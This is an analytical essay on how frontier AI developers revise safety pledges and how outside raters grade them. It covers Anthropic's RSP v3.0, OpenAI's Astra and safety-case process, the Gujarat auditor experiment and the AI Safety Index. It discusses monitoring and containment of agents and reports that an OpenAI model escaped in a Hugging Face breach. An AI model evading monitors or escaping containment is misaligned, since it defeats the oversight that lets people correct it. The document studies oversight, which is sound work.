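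Reviewers for the AI Safety Index accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta of "moving the goalposts" by weakening or removing pledges to pause development at dangerous thresholds, according to the Axios article *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. Axios notes that the institute behind the index has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk.

The best-documented change is Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy used to set out a series of "AI Safety Levels", with stricter safeguards for more capable models, and implied that Anthropic would stop developing and deploying models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped that implied pledge and the higher levels.

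Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for changing its safety policy. First, the thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high either. Second, governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. A RAND report describes the strictest security standard as "currently not possible". Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It instead separated what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

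In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund were rather negative about the change at first but became more favourable. They point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. The old pledge was also weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. But Anthropic had let people believe that the pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund understand why some of them no longer trust the company.

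They argue that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it could trigger enormous costs or a pause. A strict standard can therefore encourage a company to game the measurement, and a looser one may produce more honest reports. This argument is sound, but it applies to any threshold with consequences. If all such thresholds were removed, developers would report risks candidly, but nobody would have promised to act on them. A better remedy is to let somebody other than the developer decide whether a model has crossed the threshold.

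The timing of one change looks worse. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold of being able to do an entry-level researcher's work, but that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to produce an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the requirement. But Anthropic had not avoided the subject, since it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the same day as the announcement.

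Smaller edits can matter more to a score. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025, the same month it put its third-level safeguards into effect, it narrowed the security standard for that level to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the revision minor and recorded it in the policy's changelog. An assessor grading Anthropic on that standard would have needed to know about the edit, because it reduced what the company had to prove just as the requirement took effect.

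### OpenAI revises its framework

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sorts dangerous capabilities into "High" and "Critical". The new version allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race*. Fortune (2025) reported that this could extend to models with "critical risk", whereas OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk".

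OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives other reasons for the revision, including more frequent releases, a fast-changing field and the previous year's experience. OpenAI also described the new requirements as stronger. In the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, one critic found the structure more sensible than before and welcomed the attention to misbehaving models inside the company. But the critic objected that the safeguards sections mostly left out how much assurance OpenAI would need, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

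That gap mattered in 2026. The framework commits OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that some experts thought OpenAI might already have passed that point. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity and that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, while some work on Astra continued under tighter security.

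OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, designates Astra as Critical under the existing framework, so OpenAI did not use the rewrite to avoid that label. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt, because the promise lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, and OpenAI writes the specification. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described work on a framework for structured safety arguments, which the company wants to require before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This requirement could be stricter or looser than the old rule, depending on who judges the arguments.

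### Telling a revision from a trick

A developer that never revised its standard would also manage risk poorly, because new models bring new dangers, tests become too easy, and some old requirements prove impossible or pointless. Anthropic and OpenAI each removed some commitments and added others, and both published their reasons. Competition may well have influenced these revisions, since both companies refer to what competitors do. But openly promising less in response to competition is different from claiming the same grade for less work. Mowshowitz makes a similar distinction in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks Anthropic gave up its hard commitments, but that it showed more integrity by doing so officially than if it had silently broken them later or quietly changed the policy just before a release.

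Relaxing a requirement is more suspicious when the company was about to fail it, makes the change shortly before an assessment, and presents the new score as if it were comparable with the old one. An annual review of whether the company follows its policy will not detect this, because the company can comply fully with the weaker policy.

An assessor can check whether a score rose only because the criteria changed by scoring the same evidence under both editions of the model. Suppose Larkfield changes its criterion for level 4 access from "auditors draw their own samples of logs" to "auditors receive samples of logs". Its score rises from 3 to 4, although the security team still chooses which logs the auditors see. An assessor who also applies the old wording gets 3 again and can report that the whole increase came from the edit.

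Rescoring is harder when a company deletes a level or never defined it properly, as with Anthropic's higher safety levels. The company can still state which requirements it dropped and whether it would have met them. Anthropic's new risk reports are supposed to address any gaps between its safeguards and those it recommends for the industry, which would supply much of this information. For now, outside review of those reports is required only in narrow circumstances, so readers mostly have to trust Anthropic's description of the gaps.

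## Theory and experiments on raters who depend on the rated

A reader who has only a developer's own claim about its maturity level can still estimate how likely that claim is to be true. The estimate depends on what share of developers deserve the level and what share of the others claim it anyway.

### What a claim of level 4 is worth

If 30 of 100 developers are truly at level 4 and say so, and half of the other 70 also claim level 4 through error, optimism or deceit, then 30 of the 65 claims (46%) are true. A claim therefore raises the chance that a developer is at level 4 from 30% to 46%, but it is still more likely to be false than true.

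If an outside check removes 80% of the false claims, seven false claims remain, and 81% of all remaining claims are true. If every developer claims level 4, the claim carries no information, and the probability that it is true returns to 30%.

In general, suppose a share *p* of developers has reached the level and all of them say so, while a share *f* of the rest claims it too. The chance that a claim is true is *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*). Outside checks work by lowering *f*, but *p* matters just as much:

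| Situation | True claims | False claims | Chance that a claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 deserve level 4, no check | 30 | 35 | 46% |
| 30 deserve it, check removes 80% of false claims | 30 | 7 | 81% |
| 30 deserve it, everybody claims it | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| 10 deserve it, no check | 10 | 45 | 18% |
| 10 deserve it, check removes 80% of false claims | 10 | 9 | 53% |

With the same check, readers can be fairly confident in a claimed level when 30 developers deserve it, but the odds that the claim is true are close to even when only ten do. Few companies are likely to have mature internal assurance in a field this young, so readers should discount a claim of level 4 much more heavily than a claim of level 2.

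### When silence is bad news

In this example, every developer that keeps quiet is below level 4. More generally, Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, showed that buyers will expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable to his product. Sanford Grossman independently reached a similar result the same year.

Suppose five developers are at levels 1 to 5, and each has a certificate of its level that nobody can forge and no law requires it to show. If none of them shows it, readers assume each is at the average, level 3. The developers at levels 4 and 5 therefore show theirs. Readers now know that the remaining three average level 2, so the developer at level 3 shows its certificate too, and then the one at level 2 does. Only the developer at level 1 has nothing to gain from showing its certificate, and readers can infer its level because it hasn't.

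The argument holds only if disclosure is free and impossible to fake, and readers know that every developer has a rating to disclose. Self-assigned levels can be faked, because a developer at level 1 can announce that it is at level 4.

The last condition matters even when the certificates are genuine. Suppose there are ten developers, two at each of five levels, and only one of each pair has been assessed. The five unrated developers have no rating to publish. If the developers rated at levels 1 and 2 also stay silent, the average level of the seven silent developers is about 2.6. A developer rated at level 2 is then better off withholding its rating, because readers can't distinguish it from the unrated developers. A public register that records each assessment when it begins would make this much harder, since readers could see which developers had been assessed but had not published their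 results.

Organizations with the highest ratings sometimes don't disclose them either. A post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2018) cites research in which the highest-ranked business schools were the least likely to disclose their rankings and mid-ranked schools the most likely. Another study it cites found that restaurants with the best hygiene ratings did not display them, while those with somewhat lower ratings did, to distinguish themselves from restaurants rated lower still.

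Harbaugh and To (2017) offer an explanation in *False Modesty*. If readers have some information of their own, then among those with good news, the weakest have the most reason to boast, so boasting can look bad. Strong performers may therefore stay silent if the standard is easy to meet or if people already think well of them. They find that everybody discloses when the standard is sufficiently difficult or finely graded, or when expectations are low enough. A respected AI developer might thus have an innocent reason not to advertise level 2, but would have much less reason to hide a level 5 that few companies could reach.

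### Why a coarser grade can tell readers more

Certifiers often measure quality precisely but publish only "Pass" or "Certified". *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) shows that when assessment is expensive, coarse grades encourage companies of middling quality to apply, and that with the best coarse scheme the extra participation outweighs the lost detail.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the quality of developers' internal assurance is spread evenly from 0 to 100. An assessment takes staff time and creates security risks, so a developer will accept one only if readers will then rate it at least 40 points higher than if it had stayed out. If the assessment gives exact scores, readers assume that developers who stay out average 40, so only those at 80 or above accept. Readers then know the exact quality of the top fifth but misjudge the rest by 20 points on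 average, which makes their average error across all developers 16 points.

Now the certifier publishes only a pass, awarded at 50. If everyone above 50 applies, readers put those who pass at 75 and the rest at 25. The 50-point difference makes applying worthwhile for the whole top half. Readers' average error falls to 12.5 points, although they no longer have an exact score for anyone. (If assessment cost nothing, exact scores would win easily.)

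A frontier developer that would refuse a public rating of "level 3 out of 5" might therefore agree to seek a rating of "meets the standard". But a pass can hide a failing component, and because so much depends on one threshold, companies just below it have a strong reason to push for a pass. An assessor could deal with the first problem by giving the full scores to the board and the regulator and publishing only the pass. How serious the second problem is depends on who does the measuring.

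### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied companies that hired their own pollution auditors. The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to commission a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and the state regulator.

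The plants chose and paid their auditors, although the safeguards were strict on paper. An audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, when a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000.

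The experiment covered 473 plants, most of them textile factories, in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to new rules for the audits of 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee, initially 45,000 rupees, which covered the cost of the work.
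- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system, so reported pollution could be compared with actual pollution in both groups.

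Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, while the repeat checks found 59% of plants above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, where a plant passes without looking suspiciously clean. Only 19% of the repeat readings did. The pattern was similar across all pollutants. The shares below combine the estimates from the researchers' regression:

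| All pollutants | Old system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the limit | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings that repeat checks found within the limit | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Gap | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The new rules removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance, the same proportion that the check removed in the invented example. Assuming auditors never reported a clean reading as dirty, a report of compliance was true about 66% of the time under the old system and 92% under the new one. Some false reporting continued. Under the new rules, 39% of the auditors' readings for airborne particles still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

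Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than other plants, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. A few extremely high readings at the other plants account for part of that difference. Capping them reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which the regulator was most likely to threaten with closure or cut off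 from electricity.

### Parts that nobody can separate

The experiment tested all these changes as a package, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from any one of them. The sample was too small to test each change separately. The Gujarat results therefore would not support a scheme for AI developers that copied only the central fund.

Two comparisons that were not randomised provide weaker evidence. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. Near the end of the experiment, auditors who had recently faced a repeat check also reported more accurately at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that checks could happen there too.

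Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform support one another. Better pay alone would let auditors pocket the money and carry on as before. With repeat checks alone, an auditor known for leniency would still attract clients. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements. They also caution that they followed the reform for only two years, and that the colleges might begin to collude with the auditors over time.

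### A market with a dozen auditees

Gujarat had hundreds of plants, about 40 audit firms and an agreed way to measure smoke and wastewater, whereas frontier AI has perhaps a dozen developers to audit and few people able to examine them.

Central payment is the easiest part to copy because it needs no additional experts. An assessor paid from a common fund would not lose income by giving one developer a low rating. But if the fund were voluntary and only a few large companies financed it, any of them could threaten to leave, so contributions would have to be compulsory.

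Random assignment is harder. If four organisations can judge tests for cyberattack capabilities and two of them already work for the developer, only two are left to draw from. A new assessor may also need months to learn the company's systems. For complex settings like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. A fixed term of, say, three years that the developer cannot end early would keep much of the benefit, since the developer could not dismiss an assessor for an unwelcome report.

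These measures may still be needed in a small market, even though each assessor there has a valuable reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that market concentration can improve auditors' incentives, but say recent American history suggests that it does not keep reporting reliably honest without oversight by a regulator.

Repeat checks could work well even with very few developers, because the sample can come from within each company. Larkfield's agents might produce thousands of sessions a week, and a second team could repeat the test that uses planted unauthorised actions on some of them. The developer would have to keep the logs and the exact version of the model, or the second team would not be repeating the same test.

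Judgements are much harder to repeat than measurements. Gujarat paid its auditors to match the repeat readings. Paying two assessors in the same way to agree on a maturity level could lead each to guess what the other will say. It would be safer to tie bonuses to the parts of an assessment that a second team can reproduce.

Somebody also has to act on a bad report for it to lead to improvement. Gujarat's dirtiest plants probably cut their pollution because the regulator was likely to punish them. An honest "level 2" rating would inform readers, but the developer would have little new reason to improve if no customer, regulator or director responded to it.

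### Targets and rituals

The Gujarat results are also relevant to Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell. In the 1970s he argued that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. School tests were one of his examples. Under normal teaching, test scores can be a good guide to what pupils have learned, but once high scores become the goal, teachers start to teach to the test.

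Both parts of the law apply to maturity levels. A developer under pressure to reach level 4 may inflate its score, or it may earn the score honestly by moving staff from a danger the maturity model omits to one it lists.

Campbell described a pressure, though, and its effect depends on what resists it. Plants in both groups of the Gujarat experiment could be closed for high pollution, but auditors whom the plants did not control falsely reported compliance far less often. Independent checks can therefore greatly reduce score inflation, but they do much less to prevent neglect of whatever the scale leaves out, because even an accurate score will not reveal it.

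The British accounting scholar Michael Power raised a different objection in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditors often cannot inspect the work itself, so they inspect the systems an organisation uses to control its work. Organisations learn to make themselves easy to audit, and the audit can become a ritual that gives comfort but little information. When an audit fails, people tend to demand more auditing.

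A maturity grade for internal assurance is especially open to this criticism because the assessor is several steps removed from the work. At Larkfield, an outside assessor rates the auditors, who review the managers, who depend on the engineers, who watch the agents.

One reply to Power's criticism is that rituals can still change behaviour. An engineer who expects questions about last month's alarms may deal with this month's more promptly. A better reply is that audits can check results as well as systems. Gujarat's auditors were supposed to measure chimney emissions, and pollution fell once they had good reason to do so. Planting unauthorised actions in agent sessions is a similar test. But no instrument can measure whether a board would stop a profitable release, and Power's criticism is still largely right about that kind of governance.

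### Grades and safety cases

A developer can also write a safety case, which explains why it considers a particular activity safe, and invite others to look for flaws. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

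Larkfield might write a safety case for letting its agents run code over the next three months. The main claim would be that staff will stop any agent before it does serious damage. Three claims could support it: every agent's logs reach the monitor, the monitor flags dangerous actions within a minute, and someone on duty can shut down any agent within ten minutes. The evidence would be an inventory of agents, a test of the monitor with planted actions, and the record of a shutdown drill. A reader who discovers that the inventory omits the researchers' agents can see which supporting claim has failed and why the main claim no longer follows.

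A grade of "Level 3 for monitoring" would not reveal any of this, but directors can read it quickly and compare it with last year's or with another company's. A safety case is long and specific to one system. Its author chooses which claims to include, and good writing can make a weak step hard to notice.

OpenAI's proposal of 28 September 2026 shows how a developer might organise the challenge to such a case. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure. The case covers the model's alignment training, its containment and live monitoring of what it does. Several people can then contest it:

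- Another team member writes a "dissent report" that looks for holes in the case and gives an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders, including a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the training run.
- Internal oversight bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee, can see the case, and auditors get enough access to verify it.

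The guidelines also require tamper-proof records of what agents did during training. A run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alarm in time. OpenAI is to publish its findings after investigating a serious incident.

This is a much better design than a team grading itself. The dissent report makes it somebody's job to find faults, and a single worried executive can stop a run. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubts whether the plan would be enough but thinks OpenAI would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if it carried out the whole plan properly.

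By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced. It also stated that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's decisions about whether its protections are sufficient, with oversight from the board committee. An assessor would want to know how often these reviews happen and who decides whether they do.

The dissenter and the executives with vetoes work for the company whose training run is at stake, so the conflict of interest in Gujarat's old system remains. OpenAI could borrow from the experiment to reduce it, by drawing the dissenter by lot from qualified staff, letting an outside assessor write a second report, and rewarding both for finding flaws that others can confirm.

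All of them would also need to choose their own evidence. If Larkfield's security team decides which logs the dissenter sees, the safety case will be no more reliable than the level 4 rating Larkfield gave itself for access.

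## Grades given to AI developers from public documents

Most of the people who have graded frontier developers worked mainly from what the companies publish, without seeing logs or interviewing engineers. Their letter grades and percentages are still the only safety ratings of these companies that most customers, investors and journalists will see.

### Who grades whom, and against what

The best-known grades appear in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, particularly AI. Its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, from watermarking to whistleblower protection. Four indicators are results from safety benchmarks, but most rely on company documents.

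Seven outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a grade from A to F in the domains they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each of six domains and then averaged the six domain grades, so information sharing counts as much as existential safety.

The institute also emailed the companies a 35-question survey in April 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered. Sixteen questions were about whistleblowing, and only three were about the use of models inside the company.

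Stelling and colleagues graded only published safety frameworks. They worked for SaferAI, a research nonprofit, and used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, each with a fixed weight. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) had earlier proposed seven criteria and 21 indicators, with grades from A ("gold standard") to F ("substandard"). Stelling and colleagues consider broad criteria such as "robustness" useful but say these don't specify which practices would satisfy them.

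In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards, an organisation that promotes safe practices at frontier developers, made a narrower assessment. It gave five companies scores out of 5 based on six priority practices from its own "Control" standard. Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026), an Italian summary of a TechCrunch report, lists several of these practices, including monitoring what AI systems do inside the company, suspending work when flagged behaviour increases, and having independent parties carry out checks.

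Guidelight paid particular attention to containment plans. According to the business news site Inc. Russia, Guidelight defines a containment plan as a protocol, written in advance, that takes effect when a company detects a model trying to evade human control. The plan sets out which permissions the company withdraws, who may keep working with the model, and when to shut it down completely.

A fourth group of researchers scored each of the 16 companies that had signed the White House's 2023 voluntary commitments on 30 indicators of whether it had kept them.

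| | AI Safety Index | Stelling and colleagues | Guidelight | White House commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 9 | 12 | 5 | 16 |
| Evidence | Public sources and a survey | Published frameworks | Public sources | Public sources |
| Raters | Seven outside experts | SaferAI researchers | Guidelight | Academic and other researchers |
| Scale | A+ to F | 0–100% | Out of 5 | 0–100% |
| Highest | Anthropic, C+ | Anthropic, 34% | OpenAI, 3 | OpenAI, 83% |
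| Lowest | Mistral, F | Cohere, 8% | Anthropic and Meta | Apple, 13% |

Companies have limited chances to correct mistakes in their grades. The index's survey lets them add evidence before the experts assign grades, but the institute's published method has no step at which companies see draft grades. By contrast, when Stanford researchers scored companies on transparency in 2023, they contacted every company for a response after working out the first scores, according to Fortune (2023). Stelling and colleagues make their scores easy to dispute by publishing a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion.

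### The AI Safety Index since 2024

The 2026 index is the fourth edition. The earlier scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), its *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) and its winter *AI Safety Index Report* (2025). The highest possible score is 4.3, an A+.

| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
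| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (earlier Zhipu AI) | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
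| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |

Anthropic and OpenAI made most of their gains by summer 2025, and Anthropic's score has hardly changed since. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in 2026, but its score dropped by only 0.03, from just above the C+ cutoff of 2.3 to just below it.

Such a small drop could easily come from the raters. Suppose four experts grade each domain, giving each company 24 grades. If three of those grades fall by one step, such as from B to B-, the overall score falls by almost 0.04. The panel also shrank from eight experts in the winter edition (Los Angeles Times, *A safety report card ranks AI company efforts to protect humanity*, 2025) to seven in 2026.

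xAI's fall from 1.17 to 0.65 is too large to dismiss in this way, but its cause is unclear. Five companies answered the winter survey, according to Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, and xAI was one of them. In 2026 it did not reply. A company that ignores the survey loses twice, because taking part is itself an indicator and the answers serve as evidence for others. The experts also had more serious complaints. They saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to a decision about release. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice, and xAI's score may reflect both.

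Some of the credit has little to do with a company's own safety work. One indicator is whether the company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. A developer could have excellent safeguards and still disagree with that policy. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each received a D- for safety frameworks although neither has published one, and the institute explains that these ratings largely reflect Chinese regulation. Counting regulation seems reasonable if the grade is meant to describe how well rules constrain a company, but less so if it is meant to describe the company's own work.

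The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the summer grades do not reflect anything that came to light later, such as OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July.

### One score, from quotation to grade

Of the 37 indicators, "Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions" comes closest to assessing claims such as "our monitoring catches unauthorised agent actions". OpenAI's entry in the winter 2025 edition shows how such a claim contributes to a grade.

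Staff at the Future of Life Institute first searched OpenAI's publications. Their evidence sheet for this indicator, *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), records "No public control plan found". It then quotes OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before OpenAI deploys a model rated "High" for cybersecurity internally on a large scale. An appendix to the framework suggests safeguards such as having a second AI supervise agents' actions or requiring a human to approve them.

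The experts gave OpenAI a D for the whole "existential safety" domain and did not score this entry separately. They read it with the evidence on the domain's three other indicators: OpenAI's strategy for existential risk, its own safety research and its support for outside research.

OpenAI's other five grades were B for risk assessment, C- for current harms, C+ for safety frameworks, C+ for governance and B for information sharing. The six letter grades average 2.22 when converted to numbers. The published score is higher, at 2.31 (a C+), presumably because the institute averaged the exact domain scores before converting them to letters.

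If OpenAI had published an excellent control plan and the experts had raised this one indicator from F to A, the domain score would have risen by a full point and the overall score by 0.17, to 2.48, assuming the experts gave the four indicators equal weight. The overall grade would have stayed at C+, so it would not have shown the improvement to a customer who cared mainly about whether OpenAI could control its own agents.

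A grade can also change when the quoted text does not. The Future of Life Institute's earlier sheet for the same indicator (2025) quoted the same passage from the framework, recorded the same missing plan, and noted that OpenAI did not specify the exact safeguard. OpenAI's grade for existential safety was an F at that time and had risen to a D by winter. The rise must have come from evidence on the other three indicators or from the experts' opinion of the same evidence.

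### Governance in the framework evaluation

Stelling and colleagues score each criterion separately, so readers can look up a single item, such as internal audit, without inferring it from a domain grade. Most companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Anthropic scored 75% for describing a comparable position in detail, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a related role.

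Stelling and colleagues state that their scores assess the presence of commitments, not their quality. Microsoft's leading score of 50% on internal audit therefore means that Microsoft mentioned internal auditors, but that Stelling and colleagues found the mention incomplete. The score does not measure how good the auditors are.

The overall scores are low, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that this may be natural in a young field, since their criteria come from industries with decades of practice. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. It could do so by adopting commitments that other companies have already made, although some might be expensive to keep.

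A more worrying finding is that most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps, including a pause in development, and leave unclear who makes the final decision. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken such a promise, and internal auditors would have much the same trouble. Both could check compliance more easily if a developer replaced "we may consider pausing" with "the chief risk officer must pause the run if the monitor is offline for an hour."

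The index covers the same subject in its safety frameworks domain. It draws on SaferAI's indicators and evidence, but its own experts assign the scores. In December 2025 those experts gave Anthropic's framework a C+, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 34%. Most readers would consider a C+ passable and 34% a clear fail. The two groups probably disagreed much more about the standard than about the framework, since SaferAI's standard comes from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Because the institute uses SaferAI's material, their agreement on which developer ranks first is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent ratings would be.

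### Anthropic comes first and last

The rankings differ most sharply over Anthropic.

| Company | AI Safety Index, summer 2026 | Internal audit criterion, 2025 | Guidelight, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1st of 9 | 25% | Joint lowest |
| OpenAI | 2nd | 0% | Highest |
| Google DeepMind | 3rd | 10% | In between |
| Meta | 4th | 0% | Joint lowest |
| xAI | 7th | 10% | In between |

The index rewards breadth, and Anthropic led in five of its six domains, helped by what the Future of Life Institute calls "relatively strong transparency". For example, Anthropic publishes its system prompts (the standing instructions it gives its models) and detailed descriptions of how the models should behave. This transparency counts for little with a rater who wants to know what happens in the hour after a model tries to escape its controls. Inc. Russia reports that Meta and Anthropic received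 the lowest marks on whether they publish a containment plan, and that Guidelight found no mention of limiting a model's deployment in Anthropic's August risk report.

OpenAI did not have a formal public plan either. It earned its 3 because it had several times suspended or stopped work, including internal development and training, after safety incidents, and had described what had to happen before the work resumed. Assodigitale reports that Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, linked the improved score to the Hugging Face breach. After the breach, OpenAI disclosed more about how it isolates models that misbehave.

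OpenAI therefore earned credit for containment partly because a model had escaped. This makes some sense, because a control that a company has used in a real incident is better evidence than one that exists only in a document. But a developer with an equally good plan and no such incident could offer comparable evidence only by publishing the plan or letting outsiders watch a drill.

The companies rank differently again in the internal audit column. OpenAI, which Guidelight ranked first, has zero. Microsoft leads on that criterion, but neither the index nor Guidelight graded it. Averaging the three columns would be meaningless, because publishing system prompts does not make up for a lack of auditors. Someone who wants to know how much a developer tells the public can use the index, and someone worried about a model getting out of control will learn more from Guidelight.

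### How far the raters agree

The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential and publishes only averages, so outsiders cannot calculate how far the experts agree. A company graded by two experts would average 2.0, a C, whether both gave it a C or one gave it an A and the other an F. In the second case, readers would want to know why the experts disagreed.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that the experts' backgrounds shape their judgements, and that letting them choose their own weights makes consistent grading harder. Keeping individual grades confidential is reasonable, since an academic might hesitate to publicly give an F to a company that funds research in their field. But the institute could publish the lowest and highest grade in each domain without naming the experts. This would take little effort and would show whether a drop of 0.03 matters.

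Stelling and colleagues also say that their scoring involves subjective judgement, but their quotations allow others to repeat it. A second team could score a random 100 of the 780 pairs without seeing the original marks and count how often the two sets of marks differed. G42's promise of internal audits received 10% in one passage of the paper and 25% in another, which suggests that the second team would find some differences.

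### Controls that nobody has published

Companies object that these exercises give no credit for controls they keep private. According to Inc. Russia, a Google spokesperson said that Guidelight's report did not reflect all of the company's safety measures, but did not answer when asked whether Google had an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it had one and pointed to its existing system for assessing risk. OpenAI said that it had, and had used, a process for restricting permissions, suspending work or taking a model offline.

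Companies responded to the winter 2025 index in more general terms. OpenAI told the Los Angeles Times that it tests its models rigorously, "both internally and with independent experts". Google DeepMind said that its framework contains specific protocols for severe risks. Both statements may be accurate, but an outsider cannot learn from either whether someone independent of the managers checks that those protocols work.

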